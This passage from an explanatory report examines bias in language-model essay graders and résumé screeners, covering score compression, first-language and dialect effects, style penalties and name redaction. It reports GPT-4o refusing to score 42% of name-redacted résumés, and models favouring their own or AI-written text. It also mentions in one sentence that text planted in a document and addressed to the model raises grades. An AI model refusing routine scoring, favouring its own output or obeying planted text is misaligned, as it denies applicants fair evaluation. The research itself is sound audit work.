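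The word lists show how the feedback changed, but not how many students would notice. The lists for race and gender also depended on the assignment. Only 24% to 38% of their top words were the same for both assignments, compared with 63% to 72% for achievement, learning needs and motivation, though many of the words that differed were near-synonyms. When the researchers used names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily instead of descriptions, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Forgetting to delete a student's name is therefore probably less risky for a teacher than using software that adds a student profile to the prompt.

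### Measures for comparing real groups

A subgroup comparison needs real essays with human scores and information about who wrote them. Let S be the grader's score for an essay and H the human score. Two measures are common:

- **Overall score difference:** the average of S − H in one group minus its average in the other. If a grader scores English learners 0.6 points too low and other students 0.2 points too low, the difference is 0.4 points.
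- **Conditional score difference:** the same comparison among students with the same human score.

Most essay collections have too few students at each score to compare them directly, so researchers usually fit an equation:

S − H = a + b × group + c × H

Here "group" is 1 for English learners, say, and 0 for everyone else, and b is the conditional gap in points. Many studies instead report how much adding the group to the equation increases R², the share of the variation in errors that the equation explains. This increase does not show which group the grader favours.

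Researchers don't always use these names the same way. Huang and Wilson calculate the overall score difference from the size of each error, ignoring its direction. Their version can show that a grader makes larger errors with English learners, but not whether it scores those students too high or too low.

If a school needs only a pass or a fail, it can use measures from machine learning, which Plasencia-Calaña (2025) applies to essays in *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring*. *Equal opportunity* requires the grader to pass the same share of each group among students who deserve to pass. *Equalised odds* also requires this among students who deserve to fail, so that no group gets undeserved passes at a higher rate than another. In practice, human raters decide which students deserve to pass.

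Comparing a grader's errors between student groups takes many more essays than checking its overall accuracy. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, a school needs about 125 essays from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a quarter-point gap in average error, and about 770 for a gap of a tenth of a point. Most schools don't have that many essays from their smaller groups, so they depend on studies by testing companies and researchers.

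### How compression opens gaps

A grader can produce gaps between groups even if it has no information about students' identities and treats every essay alike. Suppose it compresses scores towards the middle of the scale and always returns:

S = 3 + 0.5 × (H − 3)

A group whose human scores average 4 gets an average of 3.5 from the grader, half a point lower, while a group that averages 2 gets 2.5, half a point higher. The overall score difference is one point, but the conditional difference is zero because every essay with a human score of 4 gets a 3.5, regardless of the writer's group.

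Compression can hide a real penalty. Suppose the same grader also takes half a point off every essay by the weaker group, perhaps because of their phrasing. Their average falls from 2.5 to 2, which matches the human average. Compression still lowers the stronger group's average by half a point, so the overall score difference appears to favour the weaker group by that amount, and only the conditional difference shows the penalty.

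#### The ETS finding on Asian American students

In a 2024 study, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of the testing organisation ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 PERSUADE essays from 1 to 6, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news site. They gave it the human raters' scoring guide but no scored examples, and didn't tell it anyone's race. The raters' scores averaged 3.7, and GPT-4o's averaged 2.8. GPT-4o scored White, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower than the raters did, but Asian American students about 1.1 points lower (3.2 compared with 4.3). This finding attracted a lot of attention. Johnson and Zhang didn't know why the gap was larger for Asian American students, but compression could explain it.

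The Asian American students were the strongest writers in the collection, with an average human score 0.6 points above the overall average. If GPT-4o's score rose by only 0.6 points for each extra point from the raters, these students would lose 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 points more than students overall, which is about the size of the gap. Compression of that size is plausible, since the raters gave 732 essays a 6 and GPT-4o gave a 6 to only three.

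However, uniform compression should also have helped Black students relative to White students, because the raters' average was lower for Black students. Instead, GPT-4o scored both groups about 0.9 points lower than the raters did. Rounding may hide a small difference, but compression mainly at the top of the scale would fit the numbers better. GPT-4o gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that the raters had given a 5, and such severe scoring would most affect whichever group had the most 5s and 6s. Comparing GPT-4o's scores for Asian American students and other students with the same human score would test this explanation.

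Other scorers have erred in the opposite direction. E-rater, an older ETS program, gave inflated scores to test-takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, possibly because some of them had memorised well-structured paragraphs. Kwako and Ormerod's trained model scored Asian students slightly higher than White students with the same human scores, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

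The penalty didn't appear in a later test of GPT-4o either. *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* (Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) used about 5,200 unpublished essays from the ASAP 2.0 collection. The prompt contained a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that had received it. GPT-4o's average score for Asian and Pacific Islander students didn't differ significantly from the raters'. GPT-4o still gave no 6s, but according to the prompt only 0.61% of essays had received one.

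Burleigh and colleagues conclude that bias was minimal, but they count a difference as practically important only if it reaches half a standard deviation. The gap in the ETS study would probably fall below that threshold. In their own data, only the difference between the scores GPT-4o gave to Black and Asian students exceeded it. That difference doesn't show that the model was biased, because the raters' scores differed in the same direction. The researchers suggest that comparing Black and Asian students whose work was equally good would be a better test.

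### Prompted models and an older scorer

The choice of measure can change which grader looks fairer. Huang and Wilson studied 541 essays by third and fourth graders. English learners made up 32% of the third graders and 46% of the fourth graders. The table shows agreement with human raters (QWK) for PEG, the older trained program, and for the three language models with the fullest prompt.

| Scorer | English learners | Other students |
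|---|---|---|
| PEG | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.63 |

All four agreed less closely with the raters when scoring English learners. PEG's errors were also significantly larger for English learners, by an average of 0.69 points on a scale from 6 to 30. The three prompted models' errors were about the same size for both groups, so by this measure they were fairer.

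The result reversed when Huang and Wilson accounted for the students' human scores. English-learner status then explained an extra 0.9% to 1.6% of the variation in the prompted models' errors, which was statistically significant for all three models. The 0.6% for PEG was not significant. Both effects are small, and the percentages don't show whether the models favoured English learners or penalised them.

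Having equal errors across groups is of little use if the errors are large. PEG's agreement with the raters differed most between the two groups, yet it agreed with them about English learners slightly more closely than any prompted model did. A school that chose the grader with the smallest gap could therefore give English learners less accurate scores than PEG would.

### Errors linked to first language

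#### Essays recognisable as non-native

Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the essays whose writers' backgrounds it had guessed. They ran the scoring in a separate session, gave the model the rubric and three scored examples, and averaged the scores from five differently worded prompts.

They then split the essays by whether GPT-4o had guessed the writer's first language correctly. Its average error was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones when it had guessed correctly, but 0.04 points smaller when it had guessed wrongly or was uncertain. Gender made little difference.

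GPT-4o's guess that a writer was non-native can't have made its scoring less accurate, because the scoring took place in a separate session. The essays it recognised as non-native presumably had the most obvious signs of a second language, such as unusual phrasing. Those signs could lead the model both to guess correctly and to weigh the language differently from the raters.

Combining all six assignments also makes GPT-4o's errors for non-native writers look larger, because two thirds of those writers (374 of 561) wrote about distance learning, where its scores were furthest from the raters' even for native speakers. Among correctly guessed essays on distance learning alone, the gap was 0.17 points. On two other assignments, about community service and extracurricular activities, the errors were smaller for non-native writers than for native ones. However, each of the five assignments other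 than distance learning had only 26 to 60 non-native writers, too few to measure a gap of this size reliably.

#### Eleven first languages

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested a model on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, with 1,100 essays from each of 11 first languages. The model was Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model that Gayed had retrained on 480 other TOEFL essays. The collection gives only a score band for each essay: low (1 to 2 points), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5). The model scored in half-point steps, and Gayed converted its scores to the same bands.

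The model chose the same band as the raters for 78% of the essays, and its QWK was 0.70. It did about equally well on all eight topics, none of which had appeared in its training. But within each band, it gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The average gap between the two groups was 0.33 points for medium essays, 0.30 for high ones and 0.21 for low ones.

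The gap had serious consequences near the boundaries between bands. Among the essays that raters put in the high band, the model agreed on 86% of those by German speakers but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. If a university required a high score, this difference would be a large failure of equal opportunity. Among the essays that raters put in the low band, the model moved up to medium about half of those by speakers of European languages but only a third of those by speakers of East Asian languages.

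Gayed found that the model did not favour the language groups with the most essays in its training set. The set had almost the same number of essays by Korean and Spanish speakers (56 and 52), but the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

Two explanations remain. The model may penalise features of East Asian writers' English that the rubric doesn't cover, or the European writers' essays may really be better than others in the same band. The "high" band includes both essays that raters scored 4.0 and essays they scored 5.0, and a perfectly accurate model would also score these a point apart.

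Gayed leaves the question open, but the published figures fit the second explanation better. For each group, the table shows the share of essays that raters put in the high band and the model's offset, which is how many standard deviations the model's scores were above or below the average for the same band.

| First language | Rated high by humans | Model's offset |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | +0.55 |
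| Hindi | 58.4% | +0.29 |
| French | 41.8% | +0.32 |
| Spanish | 41.6% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 35.8% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 31.5% | −0.10 |
| Italian | 28.5% | −0.01 |
| Chinese | 25.0% | −0.23 |
| Korean | 23.0% | −0.34 |
| Arabic | 18.1% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 17.1% | −0.34 |

The languages are in nearly the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of 0.96. A group with many excellent writers probably also has more essays near the top of each band, so an accurate model would also produce this pattern. Hindi speakers, who got high scores from the raters, have an offset close to French speakers', which is hard to explain as a preference for European writers.

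This doesn't rule out bias, since a model that penalised signs of weak English too heavily could produce a similar order. Gayed cites a study by Liu, Qi and Lu in which a retrained GPT-3.5 also overrated German speakers, and suggests that the way these speakers write may be the cause. But that study used essays from the same collection, so the width of the bands could have affected both results. The raters' original half-point scores would help to distinguish between these explanations, but they aren't public.

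### Errors in the human scores

Even exact human scores would leave a problem, because raters make random errors. Suppose one group averages 4 and another averages 2, and a student from each gets a 3. The student from the stronger group is more likely to have been unlucky with the rater, and the student from the weaker group is more likely to have been lucky. If three quarters of the variation in human scores within each group reflects real quality, the best estimates of the two essays' true quality are:

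4 + 0.75 × (3 − 4) = 3.25 and 2 + 0.75 × (3 − 2) = 2.75

A perfect grader would therefore show a conditional difference of half a point, on average, without being biased. This could explain part of the gaps that Kwako and Ormerod found between students with the same human score. Their model favoured girls over boys and White students over Black students, and the human raters also gave girls and White students higher scores on average. Johnson and Zhang reported one set of results adjusted for random error in the human ratings. Researchers can estimate the size of these errors when each essay has two independent scores.

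The errors may also be larger for one group than for another. In Huang and Wilson's study, two human raters disagreed more about English learners than about other students when scoring the development of ideas. Only 57 essays had two scores, so this is weak evidence.

These measures can also be misleading when the raters share a bias. Suppose raters take half a point off for second-language phrasing, even though the rubric covers only the argument. A grader that follows the rubric will look half a point too generous to second-language writers, while a grader that copies the raters' bias will look fair. A school that used either the overall or the conditional score difference to choose between them would pick the biased grader.

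When a test has many separate questions, researchers can match students from different groups on questions they have good reason to think are unbiased, then check whether one group does worse than its matches on the rest. Kwako and Ormerod note that PERSUADE has no such questions and that they knew of no public collection of essays that did. A school could match students on a reading test instead, but a good reader may be a poor writer, and the reading test may itself be biased.

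*Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* suggests building a shared set of essays with typical flaws in spelling, grammar and argument that a good grader should detect. If researchers add the flaws themselves, they know which version of an essay is worse without relying on a rater. They can also change the phrasing but not the argument, which tests directly whether a grader marks down a way of writing that the rubric doesn't mention.

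## Testing for reactions to writing style, layout and AI-written text

The name-swap method also works for features unrelated to race or gender, such as phrasing or layout. Audits by race and gender don't measure reactions to these features, which can affect anyone.

### The same qualifications in five presentations

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, using a US database of the skills each job needs. Every occupation had two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates. Each candidate's résumé came in five presentations:

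- bullet points
- bullet points with extra sentences that repeated the same facts
- paragraphs
- more fluent prose, like that of an AI writing tool
- garbled text, like the output of software that extracts text badly from a file

A program checked that each version kept the required facts and added no new skills. It rejected 5 of the 510 résumés.

The models scored each résumé separately, so position bias couldn't affect the results. For each pair of candidates for the same job, Chen and Xiao recorded who scored higher when both résumés used bullet points. They then presented both résumés another way and checked whether the result changed.

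| Screener | Stronger candidate scored higher | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |
| Keyword matching (BM25) | 48.8% | 4.0% |

Changing how a résumé was presented rarely changed the decisions made by keyword matching, because every version kept most of the keywords. But keyword matching ranked the stronger candidate higher less than half the time, so stability alone is of little use.

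A changed decision can also be a correction, so format can affect many decisions without changing overall accuracy. Suppose a model picks the stronger candidate in 78 of 100 pairs when the résumés use bullet points. Switching to paragraphs changes 30 decisions, 15 from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The model still picks the stronger candidate in 78 pairs, so comparing accuracy would miss the effect of format on those 30 decisions.

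Some of the changes are also smaller than a reversal, because Chen and Xiao count a change from a tie to a win. About a fifth of their pairs had two candidates at the same level, where a tiny change in either score is enough to change the decision. They don't report how often a decision changed when a model scored the same text twice. The test could also miss some bias, because both résumés in a pair always changed together. If a model gave every fluent résumé a bonus, the bonus would cancel out in the test, but it would help some real applicants over others because they choose their own formats.

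Qwen2.5 7B is the only model for which Chen and Xiao break the results down by presentation. Garbled text changed 47% of its decisions, fluent prose 40%, paragraphs 38% and repetition 25%. An employer can check for garbling by reading the extracted text the model receives instead of the original file.

All six models are small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and date from 2024. The percentages are a reason to run this test on a current model, but they don't predict the result.

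Newer models seem much harder to sway with layout, at least on questions with a definite answer. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three models choose between a correct answer in plain text and a wrong one with headings, labels and typeset equations. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the correct answer in 98% of 500 cases, gpt-oss-120b in 95% and Gemma 4 26B in 91%.

The three models made more mistakes when the wrong answer cited made-up studies and institutions, picking the correct answer in only 79%, 71% and 51% of cases. The difficulty of the questions probably doesn't explain this, because the models did far better (99%, 92% and 93%) on questions from the same collection when the wrong answer only sounded more confident. The experiment didn't include essays, but a grader that reacted the same way would reward students for inventing sources.

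### Penalties for writing style

For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 20 maths problems, 20 programming tasks and 20 essay questions. They rewrote each answer with grammar mistakes, in slang, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers, while trying to keep the content the same. Two models graded every version from 1 to 10. The prompt told them to judge only whether the content was correct and not to penalise grammar, style or non-standard English.

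The essays lost points anyway:

| Average points lost by essays | Slang | Non-native phrasing | Grammar mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.90 | 1.35 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Llama penalised slang so consistently that most of the 20 essays probably lost exactly two points. In programming, no penalty was statistically significant. In maths, the only significant penalty was Qwen's 0.40 points for non-native phrasing. Neither that penalty nor Qwen's 0.30 points for grammar mistakes in essays would remain significant after correcting for the study's 18 comparisons.

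Phrasing doesn't affect whether a maths answer is right, but a reader has to get an essay's argument from its wording. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that models associate slang with poor content because the two often occur together in training text, but slang may also have made some of the arguments less precise. The researchers wrote and rewrote the answers themselves, and they don't report having an independent grader check that the rewritten essays were as good as the originals. The maths and programming answers were all correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether style affects partial credit, where a grader has more room for judgement. Both models date from 2024.

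### Dialect

Dialect can be a proxy for race even when a text has no name on it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues drew attention to this in a 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, which *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites. Developers have replaced the models of that time, but later tests still find the problem.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that when a text was in African American English rather than standard American English, all 19 models tested rated its tone as less professional and its writer as less educated and less employable. The difference in employability ratings was statistically significant for 14 of the models. These results were much more uniform than the study's results for names. African American English has its own consistent grammar, so using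 it isn't a sign of carelessness.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found dialect bias in how models judged tweets, whether the tweets were shown alone or in pairs. Telling the models which dialect they were reading made the bias worse, so explaining a writer's dialect in the prompt could backfire.

Tweets are far more informal than most job applications. Résumés use short, conventional phrases, so they may contain little dialect. School essays, written answers to application questions and interview transcripts probably contain more, and graders and screeners need separate tests on these kinds of text.

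### Preference for AI-written text

Many applicants now use AI to write or polish their applications. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether a model favours its own writing. They took 2,245 human-written résumés from before AI writing tools became common and had each model write a new opening summary based on the rest of the résumé. The model then chose the stronger of the human summary and its own, shown in random order.

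The researchers define self-preference as how often the model chooses its own summary minus how often it chooses the human one. GPT-4o's figure of 82% therefore means it would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%.

A model might choose its own summary because it is better. To allow for this, Xu and colleagues fitted a regression that included the summaries' length, vocabulary, grammar, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé. If β is the remaining effect of authorship, the self-preference between two summaries that are equal in all these ways is:

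self-preference = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1)

Before this correction, eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, by 26% to 98%. After it, self-preference was still 67% to 82% for the larger models, but only 28% for Mistral 7B and 12% for Llama 3.2 3B. The preference for AI text also remained when the models polished the human summary instead of writing a new one.

These measures can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also recruited people online to compare summaries. Three large models usually chose their own summary even when people preferred the human-written one. However, only three people judged each model's summaries against human-written ones, with 30 pairs each.

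The name "self-preference" may also be misleading, because much of the effect could be a preference for AI writing in general. When the models chose between their own summaries and another model's, with quality controlled for, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12% to 15.5%. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference.

#### The effect on shortlisting

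Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each run, they entered five applicants twice, once with the human-written summary and once with the model's, and the model picked four of the ten résumés for interviews. An unbiased model would pick two of each kind on average. Résumés with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be picked, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in sales and accounting.

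Half of the applicants in each simulated pool used the same AI as the employer, which is unlikely in practice. If nearly everyone used it, nobody would gain much, but the few who wrote their own summaries would still be at a disadvantage.

#### Two remedies

The simpler remedy was an instruction not to consider or infer whether a human or an AI had written the résumé. The other was a majority vote between the model and two very small models that had little or no self-preference. These are the results after controlling for quality:

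| Self-preference | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Instruction | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Majority vote | 30% | 23% | 29% |

The vote may be less useful than it looks. If both small models chose at random, they would agree with each other half the time, and the large model's vote would then make no difference. This alone would cut GPT-4o's self-preference from 82% to 41%, but it would also halve the large model's advantage over guessing when one résumé really is better. Xu and colleagues measured only the bias, so an employer who tries this should check that the panel can still find the stronger candidate.

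#### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2024. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. They matched 50 real CVs to each of ten job advertisements and had 11 models write a cover letter for every match. Nine of those models then scored the applications from 1 to 10. The experiment included no human-written letters, so it can't show whether newer models still prefer AI text to human text.

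When the scoring models were given only the letters, those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and those by Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 below. When the models were also given the CV, the largest average advantage for any writer fell to 0.12 points.

The models also showed little preference for their own letters. With the CV included, Gemini 3.5 Flash rated its own letters 0.14 points above average, but the nine models together rated them 0.12 above, so almost none of the preference was specific to Gemini. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the strongest self-preference, rating its own letters 0.22 points above average, compared with 0.10 from all nine models. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no self-preference.

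Small differences can still matter near a cutoff. Pagan and colleagues simulated a job where the 25 stronger candidates all used Llama 3.1 8B to write their letters and the 25 weaker ones all used DeepSeek V3.2. About two more of the stronger candidates fell out of the top 25 than when everyone used Llama. This was the worst combination of models, and few applicants are likely to run a small model on their own computer when they can use a free chatbot.

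The two studies explain the preference differently. Xu and colleagues suspect that models recognise their own writing. Pagan and colleagues found that measurable features, such as readability and similarity to the job advertisement, predicted the scores almost as well as knowing which model wrote the letter, and they conclude that the models react to style. But such features may also reveal which model wrote a letter. GPT-5, for example, averaged 44 commas per letter, while no other model averaged more than about 30.

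There is less evidence on essays. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for an Estonian school exam and then graded them. It gave 19 of them full marks, and the average was 26.95 out of 27, compared with 18.2 for students' essays. This doesn't prove self-preference, because its writing instructions included guidance based on the marking criteria and no human graded the AI-written essays.

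Text planted in a document and addressed to the model can also raise its score, as Karjus and colleagues found.

### Looking for biases nobody has listed

All of these experiments tested a feature that researchers already suspected of causing bias, but some biases would be hard to guess. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) reports that most models rated a résumé that sounded sceptical of AI lower than other versions of the same résumé. The sceptical version was professional and constructive, and emphasised checking AI's work and keeping people in charge.

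The most direct way to search for these biases is to list everything in a document that shouldn't affect its score, then change one item at a time and rescore the document. On a résumé, the list might include the order of the sections, the date format, British or American spelling and a hobby. As with names, the operator also has to rescore some unchanged documents. A long list will produce false alarms, so each apparent bias needs a second test on new documents.

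#### Regression on text features

Regression can check many features at once without any rewriting. For essays that people have already scored, the operator measures features such as length, spelling mistakes and rare words, then fits:

S − H = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

S is again the model's score, H is the human score, and each x is a feature. A positive b means the model rewards the feature more, or penalises it less, than the human raters do.

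Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, provide the figures for such a comparison. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 real psychology assignments from three British universities. The researchers measured 33 text features, combined them into six groups and used the groups in separate regressions to predict the human marks and the models' average marks. The table gives the effects in percentage marks per unit of each group, on the 608 assignments they kept for testing. Because both regressions use the same assignments and features, the difference between a group's two effects equals its effect in a regression on the errors.

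| Feature group | Human marks | Models' marks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and information density | 0.98 | 0.84 | −0.14 |
| Rich and varied vocabulary | 0.58 | 0.73 | +0.15 |
| Sentence complexity and readability | 0.01 | 0.34 | +0.33 |
| Lexical density or cohesion | −0.11 | 0.01 | +0.12 |
| Conversational or formal style | −0.52 | 0.14 | +0.66 |
| Informal style | 0.14 | −0.11 | −0.25 |

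Corsi and colleagues highlight sentence complexity, which predicted the models' marks but not the human ones. The gap between models and humans is twice as large for conversational or formal style. This gap is easy to miss because the effect of style is not statistically significant for either group alone. The estimate is imprecise, but the gap deserves a follow-up test that changes only the style.

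The features, together with the university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' marks and 11.1% in the human marks. Much of this gap comes from score compression, so it overstates how much more sensitive the models were to style. Because the models' marks were only about 50% to 70% as spread out as the human marks, an effect of the same number of points makes up a larger share of their variation.

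Résumés have no human scores to subtract. An operator can instead compare different texts about the same applicant, which keeps qualifications constant, as Pagan and colleagues did with cover letters. In their regression, similarity to the job advertisement raised scores most, with nearly three times the effect of readability. A recruiter might want letters tailored to the job but not letters that repeat the advertisement, and the regression doesn't separate the two.

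#### Comparing models and reading the disagreements

An operator can also have several models score the same documents and then read the ones with the largest disagreements. If one model scores an essay 2 and another scores it 5, at least one of them is probably reacting to something it shouldn't. A teacher who reads a few dozen such essays may notice, for example, that many contain dialogue, and can then test whether dialogue affects the scores.

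Comparing models with one another can't reveal a bias they all share. In Corsi and colleagues' study, all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, against the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these shared errors may come from the human marks, because one harsh marker makes all three models look generous. But the models agreed most closely with one another at the university where they agreed least with the human markers, so agreement between models is poor evidence that a score is right.

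*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for new biases. The program starts with a list of seven known biases and pairs of answers, one better than the other. One model rewrites the worse answer to exploit a known bias, for instance by making it longer, and the model under test picks an answer and explains its choice. The first model then reads the explanations for the wrong choices and suggests new biases that might have caused those choices. The program tests each suggestion on a separate set of questions, adds those that pass to the list and repeats the process.

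The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small models. One was a preference for new or unusual information. Some of the others may not be real, because the search counted any suggested bias that raised the error rate at all, and a small rise can happen by chance.

#### Why the search never ends

Lai and colleagues also ran a single round of the search on different amounts of data. They found 12 biases in Mistral 7B using a quarter of a collection of about 9,000 examples, 18 using half, 20 using three quarters and 27 using all of it. The count also rose with more data for the other two models. A search that has run out of examples may therefore have missed some of a model's biases.

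Rare features are especially easy to miss. If one application in 1,000 mentions a particular kind of career break, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing none. Other biases may appear only when features occur together, for example if a model penalises slang only in short essays. Thirty features that are each present or absent form 435 pairs and more than a billion combinations, so testing every combination is impractical. Regression finds only the effects of features that someone thought to measure, and any update to the model may change the results.

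A general warning about bias may help a model a little, even when nobody has found the specific bias. Yin, Wu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 review its own decisions for any systematic bias, without saying which kind. When the wrong answer contained invented citations, its accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.8%. It reached 84.4% when they named the bias.

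## Reducing bias with redaction, instructions and score adjustment

An operator who can't change a model can still change its input and instructions, or adjust its scores. Most research on these remedies concerns hiring, where some employers deleted names from applications before language models existed.

### Deleting names

If two applications differ only in the name, deleting it makes them identical, so any gap the name caused disappears. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Five models scored each résumé from 1 to 10 under twelve men's and twelve women's first names, and the overall score averaged 0.16 points higher with women's names than with men's. When a program replaced every name with a marker, the gap almost vanished.

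That was bound to happen, because redaction had made the two texts in each pair identical. The experiment therefore can't show how well redaction works on real applications, where men's and women's résumés differ in more than the name. Scores also varied by chance, since even with the temperature at zero, the models gave two identical texts the same score only 83% of the time.

In the same experiment, GPT-4o refused to score 42% of the applications that had a marker in place of the name, which the researchers blame on a conflict with its safety filter. An employer that deletes names should count refusals, because an applicant without a score may be dropped from the process. Giving every applicant the same ordinary name might prevent the refusals, but the researchers didn't try it.

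### What a résumé reveals without a name

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, measured how much evidence of gender remained in résumés as they removed more of the text. They had 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms. They paired each man with a woman who had similar skills, experience and education, then trained a language model, BigBird, to tell the men's résumés from the women's. The pairing kept the model from just learning that men and women apply for different jobs.

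The table gives the results as an AUC, which is the chance that the program correctly tells which is which when given one man's résumé and one woman's, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Deleted from the résumés | AUC |
|---|---|
| Names, contact details, gendered words and hobbies | 0.82 |
| Also the 1,000 most revealing words | 0.78 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing words | 0.72 |
| Also the 20,000 most revealing words | 0.64 |
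| Also the 40,000 most revealing words | 0.54 |

The researchers also trained a screener to predict which applicants the firms had contacted. Its predictions stayed about as accurate until word deletions had lowered the AUC of a program guessing applicants' gender to about 0.7, then got worse. By that point the employer would have deleted about 10,000 different words, and the program could still often tell men from women.

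The real effect of these deletions could be better or worse than measured. Parasurama and Sedoc didn't retrain BigBird after each deletion, and a program trained on the shortened résumés might find other clues. On the other hand, the screener learned from recruiters' past decisions. If those recruiters favoured one gender, some of the measured drop in performance only shows that the screener became worse at copying their decisions.

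*Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (2022), another study from before chatbots, reports an AUC of 0.94 for predicting gender from 900,000 anonymised résumés. It also describes an attempt to replace gendered words with neutral ones, and concludes that a complete list of such words may be impossible to write, especially in several languages.

### Languages, hobbies and volunteering

Current models don't need training to pick up these clues. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on résumés without names. The researchers collected 100 job descriptions from Singapore, leaving out any that required a particular language or ethnicity. For each job, a model wrote one plausible but imperfect résumé. The researchers then made 40 more versions of each résumé by adding four lines at the end about languages, activities,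 volunteering and hobbies, which gave 4,100 résumés in total.

The added lines suggested a man or a woman who was Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian (the study's term). One of the Chinese men spoke Mandarin, belonged to a robotics club, repaired electronics as a volunteer and built computers. One of the Malay women spoke Malay, danced, taught traditional dance to children and performed at weddings. Each of the eight groups had five profiles.

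The models that the researchers asked to guess identified ethnicity and gender almost perfectly, with F1 scores (where 1 means no mistakes) of 0.93 to 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.91 to 0.98 for gender. With only the language line, Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97 for ethnicity but did little better than chance on gender (0.47). Adding activities raised the gender score to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98.

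Deleting the language line would not always hide ethnicity, because several of the profiles mention a mosque, a temple or a traditional dance, which would reveal it on their own. In the tests on models, the researchers always removed the language line last, so they didn't test what a model could guess from the other three alone.

#### Who came out ahead

The models compared résumés containing the added lines with the originals, in both orders, and could call a tie. They also scored every résumé separately from 1 to 100, and the researchers noted which groups had a résumé with the top score for each job.

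Chinese men did best in both tests. Their average rank was 1.32 in direct comparisons and 2.25 in separate scoring, where 1 is best and 8 is worst. Chinese and Caucasian groups generally ranked above Malay and Indian ones. Indian candidates did worst in direct comparisons, and Malay women did worst in separate scoring.

In direct comparisons, the gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked groups averaged about 6.5 percentage points. Chance alone would produce some gap among eight groups, so the stronger evidence of bias is that the models largely agreed on the order. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was between 0.42 and 0.73.

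Some of the preference could be for useful skills, since experience in a robotics club may be relevant to an engineering job. To check this, Tan, Khoo and colleagues reran the comparisons with four smaller models and added only the language line. The version with Mandarin still won most often in all four. The gap between the best and worst languages was 13.3 points for GPT-5 mini and 0.8 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The preference for Mandarin could still be for a useful skill, because about three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese and an employer there might value Mandarin without listing it as a requirement.

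The researchers deliberately packed several stereotypes into each profile and describe the experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of real discrimination. Even so, the results matter because recent models ranked minority women near the bottom in Singapore, whereas in the American name-swap tests they mostly favoured female candidates and those with Black-sounding names, or showed no clear gap. A screener that passes an American audit may therefore fail one in another country.

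### The cost of deleting more

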